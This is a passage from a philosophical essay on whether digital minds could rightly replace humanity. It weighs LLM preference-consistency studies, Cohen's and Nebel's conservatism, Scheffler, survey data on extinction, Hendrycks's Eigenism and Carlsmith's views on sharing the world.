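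The rankings may also be less coherent than they first appeared. Mazeika and colleagues treated leftover inconsistencies as noise around a single scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption with a rule. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule in patterned ways that noise around one scale can't explain. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge what *somebody else* wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and also found that no single scale of preferences could reproduce the models' answers.

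Together these studies suggest that language models have absorbed a great deal from us, though not as reliably as Yudkowsky demands. A single consistent scale may be the wrong test of whether models inherited our values, since people are inconsistent too and Heylighen thinks this helps them adapt. The exchange rates look more like badly distorted weights than like missing values. None of these studies tested whether a model lacks something as basic as the desire for novelty or for real rather than imaginary friends. Researchers could ask models to choose between whole futures, including Yudkowsky's endless replay, and then check whether agents built on those models act in line with those choices when given a long task and plenty of freedom.

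### Human values or human beings

Yudkowsky wants a future of sentient beings with enjoyable and varied experiences, who are in touch with something real and who learn, discover and choose freely. His description doesn't mention the human species, so the octopuses or a civilisation of digital minds might qualify. A designer who accepted the whole argument would have to give those digital minds friendships, curiosity and a dislike of repetition, which would probably make them need more resources than a simple pleasure machine. If they still needed fewer resources than people, a maximiser would have the same reason as before to replace us with them.

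The argument gives a reason to preserve human beings only if human values include valuing human beings themselves, as most people's do. A father wants his daughter to live, and a stranger who shared all her tastes and principles would not console him for her death. A successor that inherited all his values would presumably want her to live too.

But copying a partial value can change its object. If engineers gave a machine the father's love of his own child, it might love its own copies and care nothing for the girl. To prevent this, they would have to give it the wish that *she* should live, and similar wishes about everyone else. Some people, such as Shiller and Faggella, would accept humanity's end in some circumstances, and a successor that shared their values might let humanity end.

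Even a successor that valued humanity for its own sake would have to decide how to combine that value with its others. If humanity's survival is one term in a sum, enough happiness elsewhere can outweigh its loss. If everything else is multiplied by it, human extinction would reduce the value of the future to zero. But if the multiplier depends only on whether humanity survives, a maximiser could meet the condition by keeping one comfortable town and giving the rest of the universe to the machines.

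## Replies that reject maximising value

A maximiser keeps the comfortable town only because keeping it produces more total value. Several philosophers object to treating valuable things this way. They can accept that machines might have as much final value as people, or more, and still deny that anyone ought to exchange one for the other.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made the best-known case against maximising value near the end of his life. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one. Cohen says such a person treats the old statue as a mere vessel of beauty. In his view, its destruction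 is a loss to regret even though the world now contains more beauty.

Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value in it. Someone can value it as the particular thing it is, which gives it particular value, or because of its special relation to her, which gives it personal value. A medieval bridge has particular value, and even a visitor with no ties to the town can see that something would be lost if a handsomer bridge replaced it. A grandmother's chipped cup has personal value for her grandchild, though other people have little reason to want it. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything.

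Humanity could have both particular and personal value. Its particular value would give even a Martian with no stake in human affairs a reason to keep it going, while its personal value would give reasons mainly to us, because humanity is ours. Particular value matters most in Shiller's comfortable extinction, where nobody dies early but humanity still comes to an end, much as a college does when it stops admitting students.

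Cohen didn't think the bias should always prevent replacement. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, states the condition for replacing something as y − x > Δ(x), where x is the value of the existing thing apart from the bias, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the existing thing's particular value. In the earlier example with 1,000 units of resources, humans produced 5,000 units of value and the other minds could produce 20,000. To rule out replacement, humanity's particular value would have to be at least 15,000, three times the value of all the human lives. If the other minds became ten times as productive, it would have to be at least 195,000. A moderate bias would therefore protect humanity from replacement by slightly better successors, but not by the enormously better ones that the argument for displacement concerns.

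Bader also objects that if things gain extra value by existing, the replacement will gain it too as soon as it exists. Before the exchange, we stand to lose x and Δ(x) and to gain only y. Afterwards, the world has also gained Δ(y). We should therefore dread the exchange beforehand but may have to be glad of it later. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that others must respect. Since this status isn't an extra quantity of value, a larger quantity elsewhere doesn't automatically outweigh it.

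Nebel argues that some things, people above all, are worth caring about for their own sake, so we have reason to want things to go well for them, and continuing to exist is usually good for them. But many philosophers hold that existing can't be better for someone than never having existed, because if they had never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse. If so, a woman killed to make room for a digital mind loses something, but the digital mind loses nothing if nobody builds it. A maximiser just weighs the value lost by killing her against the value gained by building the mind. On Nebel's view, we have no reason to build digital minds for their own sake, however many we could build.

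This protects existing people well, but less clearly protects humanity. It counts against a comfortable extinction only if somebody or something is worse off. Nebel is inclined to think that friendships and ecosystems have a good of their own, and that a friendship is worse off for ending. One could say the same of a species, though readers who doubt that anything can be good or bad *for* a friendship won't be persuaded.

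Not everything valuable needs to last. Nebel points out that we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing for ever, and that a conversation can reach its proper end. Someone who thinks of humanity as more like a conversation than a statue could accept that it will end one day, but still object to ending it early to make way for beings that would produce value more efficiently.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases without giving up maximisation, by treating properties such as historical significance as sources of final value. A new bridge can't have the old bridge's past, so perhaps it was never the better bridge. Humanity would do well by this standard, but its history would count only as one value among others in the total to be maximised.

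### What came before us

Suppose a conservative had been watching the Earth 66 million years ago and could have deflected the asteroid that was about to wipe out most of the dinosaurs. Cohen's principle sometimes requires people to preserve things, as well as to refrain from destroying them, so the watcher would have had a reason to deflect it. But then mammals might have stayed small, and human beings would probably never have evolved. It seems awkward for us to rely on a principle that, if followed then, would probably have kept us from existing.

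A conservative could say that humans are so much better than dinosaurs that the gain exceeded the dinosaurs' particular value. This reply makes the problem worse, because a bias toward existing value that is weak enough to permit replacing dinosaurs with humans may also be weak enough to permit replacing humans with machines that surpass us by as much as we surpass dinosaurs.

It is better to accept that the watcher had a good reason to save the dinosaurs. Reasons to preserve things depend on what exists when somebody has to choose. A woman who had a son at sixteen can believe that she had good reason to wait, and also be very glad that he exists. Her gladness doesn't show that she ought to have had him then. Similarly, our being glad to exist doesn't show that the watcher should have let the asteroid hit, and the gladness of future machines wouldn't show that we should make way for them.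 The conservative has to accept the change of attitude that troubled Bader, but people accept it in ordinary cases too.

Personal value avoids the problem because the dinosaurs weren't ours. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that the bias towards existing things really rests on attachment to what is ours. Quigley borrows an example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler about Jill, a painter who cares about paintings and not about the total amount of art in the world. She might destroy one of her own works to paint another that she knows will be worse. So one can value particular things without favouring those that already exist. Quigley thinks the bias arises because people become attached to the things that make up their lives. Losing those things hurts, and someone who was always ready to replace them with something better would never be content.

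This is convincing about spouses and houses. But a maximiser can count the pain and discontent that a replacement causes as reasons against it, and Quigley says the account is compatible with a sophisticated form of maximising. Attachments also change, and after three generations with kindly machines as nurses and teachers, people might be more attached to the machines than to the prospect of human grandchildren.

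### Whether successors of another kind would do

Nebel describes Scheffler's own version of conservatism, on which valuing something is partly seeing oneself as having reasons to preserve it. Valuing also requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with what doesn't exist yet. So we can value humanity now but can't yet value the particular digital minds that might replace it. However, nobody is acquainted with the human beings of the year 2200 either. The argument supports favouring them only if they belong to something we already know and value, such as a family, a language or the species.

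In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that our lives depend on people who aren't born yet more than we realise. He asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He also considers a world like that of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart in both cases. Looking for a cure for cancer, reforming a government or writing a work of scholarship would seem less worthwhile. He suspects that even pleasures with no obvious connection to the future would suffer. If he is right, the future existence of strangers matters to people's lives now, including the lives of people who consider themselves selfish.

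Whether it would help to learn that conscious machines will be around after the last human being depends on what one is doing. A mathematician might be content if any mind could use her theorem. A novelist who writes about jealousy and hunger would want readers who could understand both. A doctor who studies childhood leukaemia needs there to be children, and someone who teaches his daughter the family's prayers probably hopes that her children will say them. So Scheffler's argument gives us a reason to want successors who would continue what we do, and for some activities those successors have to be human.

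A maximiser would count the last generations' discouragement as one more harm to weigh. But the argument suggests that the extinction Shiller describes would be less comfortable than he supposes, because the people quietly dying out might find little worth doing.

### When people think extinction is uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how much the human future matters to people's judgments. They adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will see a bigger difference in badness between the first two outcomes, whereas someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also ends the human future, will see a bigger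 difference between the last two.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. They then repeated all five with 855 Americans, and two of them with 196 Oxford students. These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
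| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survives | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Humanity will have a very long and much better future if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The increase for sterilisation among Americans could have been due to chance (p = 0.059), but the other results held up. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering, but give the long-term future more weight when something draws their attention to it.

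The original team ran these replications. In a later project, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), who include one member of that team, asked more simply whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent said it would, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, they thought that even a painless extinction would be bad.

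These results give maximisers some support. Participants thought extinction was worst when it deprived humanity of a wonderful future, as one would expect if they were counting the good that the future would contain. Successors might supply as much good or more. But in that version participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, so they never had to consider successors who preserved that knowledge and culture. People also seem unsure about the total view. In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

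A sixth version of the experiment would be more useful than any of these. In it, happy, conscious machines would carry on human science and art after the last human died. If people still found human extinction uniquely bad, they would be objecting to the loss of human beings and not only to the loss of a good future.

### Not replacing one's family

Someone can oppose replacing human beings without claiming that they are better than their successors. Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. Her objection comes from "a preference toward my own kind", which she compares to her preference for her own relatives. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she doesn't think she needs a theory that ranks them as the best people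 available.

Like Williams's loyalty to humanity, this preference explains why people resist replacement, but it doesn't rank the outcomes. In a reply to readers, Panickssery accepts that it would be strange to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects humans to agree on preferring humanity because they all belong to it. That works as long as everyone with a say is human, but once digital minds have a say, they can prefer their own kind on the same grounds.

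Another reader objected that people also have a hardwired wish to hurt those who oppose them, which they try to suppress. But love of one's family survives reflection much better than vindictiveness does. Few parents, after thinking it over, wish they cared no more about their children than about strangers.

The harder question is what counts as one's own kind. Panickssery would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She compares this with human evolution from chimpanzee-like ancestors, and contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The chimps might have come to admire the llamas and agreed to the plan, so descent must matter as well as endorsement. But parents don't love an adopted daughter less because she has none of their genes.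 If a shared life can make her family, it might do the same for a machine that grew up among people.

Cohen was uneasy about gradual change even when it is voluntary. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* discusses his example of a man who keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen calls this a "ghastly scenario", though the paper says this is open to question. Some people already have artificial hips and pacemakers, so it may be unclear at what point such replacement becomes ghastly.

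### Counting well-being by connection

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks tries to make partiality precise. According to *Eigenism*, an agent should evaluate an outcome by multiplying each being's well-being, w, by its connectedness to the agent, c, and adding up the results (S = Σ c·w). Connectedness measures how much of the agent's "pattern" the being carries, meaning the memories, values, relationships and so on that make the agent who it is. The agent can also be a community.

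The formula is egoism if c is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if c is the same for everybody. Hendrycks prefers a measure that gives less credit for information that many others carry. In the simplest version, the carriers of a piece of information split the credit for it equally.

Suppose a community consists of two people, Ana and Ben, each with a well-being of 50. Its pattern consists of ten equal pieces of information. Four are Ana's alone, such as her memories of her mother, and four are Ben's alone. They share the other two, their language and some arithmetic, and split the credit for them. Each person therefore gets credit for five of the ten pieces and has a connectedness of 0.5, so S = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50.

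Now add 98 digital minds, each with a well-being of 20, that know only the language and the arithmetic. A hundred carriers now share the credit for those two pieces:

| Who exists | Total connectedness of Ana and Ben | Total connectedness of the digital minds | S | Ordinary total of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Ana, Ben and 98 digital minds | 0.804 | 0.196 | 44.12 | 2,060 |
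| Ana, Ben and 998 digital minds | 0.8004 | 0.1996 | 44.01 | 20,060 |
| 1,000 digital minds only | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 20,000 |

Someone maximising the ordinary total would favour adding the digital minds, and would even prefer a world with only the digital minds to one with only Ana and Ben. On Hendrycks's formula, adding the digital minds makes things worse, and replacing Ana and Ben with them is a disaster, because eight of the ten pieces disappear. More digital minds can't make up for this loss, because even a million interchangeable minds would still share a connectedness of 0.2.

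But the formula limits only the effect of numbers. If each digital mind had a well-being of 300, replacing Ana and Ben would raise S to 0.2 × 300 = 60, above the original 50. *Eigenism*'s result about huge populations assumes that the newcomers are barely happy, but Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries might be far happier than any human being. Good copies are also a problem for the formula. If one machine carried all ten pieces and had a well-being of 51, replacing both people with it would raise S.

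It is unclear whether the weights are justified or whether Hendrycks chose them to get this result. The paper lists the properties that a good measure should have, including a penalty for redundancy, and then picks a measure that has them. Hendrycks admits that better measures may exist and that the penalty isn't essential to the theory. The best independent example in the paper is a warehouse with the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, where shredding 999 of them does little harm if the play survives. But this example is about preserving information, and well-being seems different. Suppose a thousand identical minds are in agony, and nobody else carries their pattern. The formula divides the weight among them, so their combined agony counts for no more than the agony of one such mind would.

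The paper's illustrative estimates for a typical person, which are based partly on guesses, also raise doubts. The person's own weight is 0.577, an only child's is 0.085, and a close AI companion's is 0.070, if the companion is sentient. The family dog gets 0.0038, while all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together get 0.0049. Making the dog a little happier would therefore count for more than three quarters as much as doing the same for nearly everyone on Earth. Hendrycks gives separate reasons not to harm strangers, based on the benefits of cooperation, but few people will think these weights describe what strangers are worth.

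A simpler part of the argument is more persuasive. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that turns electricity into intense bliss. Doing so would betray the residents, even if it raised total well-being, because the city isn't the mayor's to give away. This explanation relies on what a public office is for and doesn't require anyone to measure shared information.

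### Sharing the world with other minds

The mayor's case changes if the machine already lives in Chicago. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks how people should treat beings with very different values when the two have to share a world. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, and Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would treat human beings much as Clippy would. Most people are nicer than Clippy, or should be, in that they give some weight to what others want simply because others want it. They also respect boundaries, such as those around other people's bodies, homes and countries.

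Carlsmith's example is a sect of people who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Others might think this a dreadful waste of steel, but in a liberal society it is none of their business. Carlsmith then supposes that the sect is unusually clever and hard-working and, without cheating anyone, comes to own most of the world. Everyone else keeps a large and secure share, but most of the galaxies will become paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it is very different from an invasion and doesn't justify the violence that people may use against someone trying to kill them.

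This answers the displacement argument differently from Cohen. Humans don't have to be irreplaceable, or better than digital minds, to have a right to their own lives and property. A maximiser who takes these from people to make happier minds wrongs them, and the same rule forbids humans to enslave or destroy digital minds for human benefit. Carlsmith thinks people should probably include digital minds when they decide how to share power over the future, and he is open to including some that may not be conscious. He adds that tolerance has practical advantages, particularly if humans and AIs have roughly comparable power for a time and each side would lose by fighting.

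Dividing up resources can't settle every dispute. One reader of Panickssery's post suggested giving everything within a billion light years to people with ordinary values and the rest to those who want to maximise value impartially. Another replied that some people want to protect wild ecosystems while others want to abolish them because animals suffer there, and that neither side will accept a distant galaxy as compensation. Carlsmith would let people cross a boundary to stop torture, so he needs a view about which harms are serious enough to justify crossing one.

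Respecting boundaries doesn't guarantee that human beings will survive, either. The voluntary human extinction that Shiller describes would cross no one's boundaries. Digital minds could also displace people lawfully, by outbidding them for land and energy year after year. Carlsmith admits that a future could respect everyone's property and still contain no love, joy or consciousness.

Digital minds can claim a share of the world only once they exist, so people who decide not to create them take nothing from anyone. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that we should wait until we are much more ready than we are now, but he fears that people won't wait and will need a better plan.
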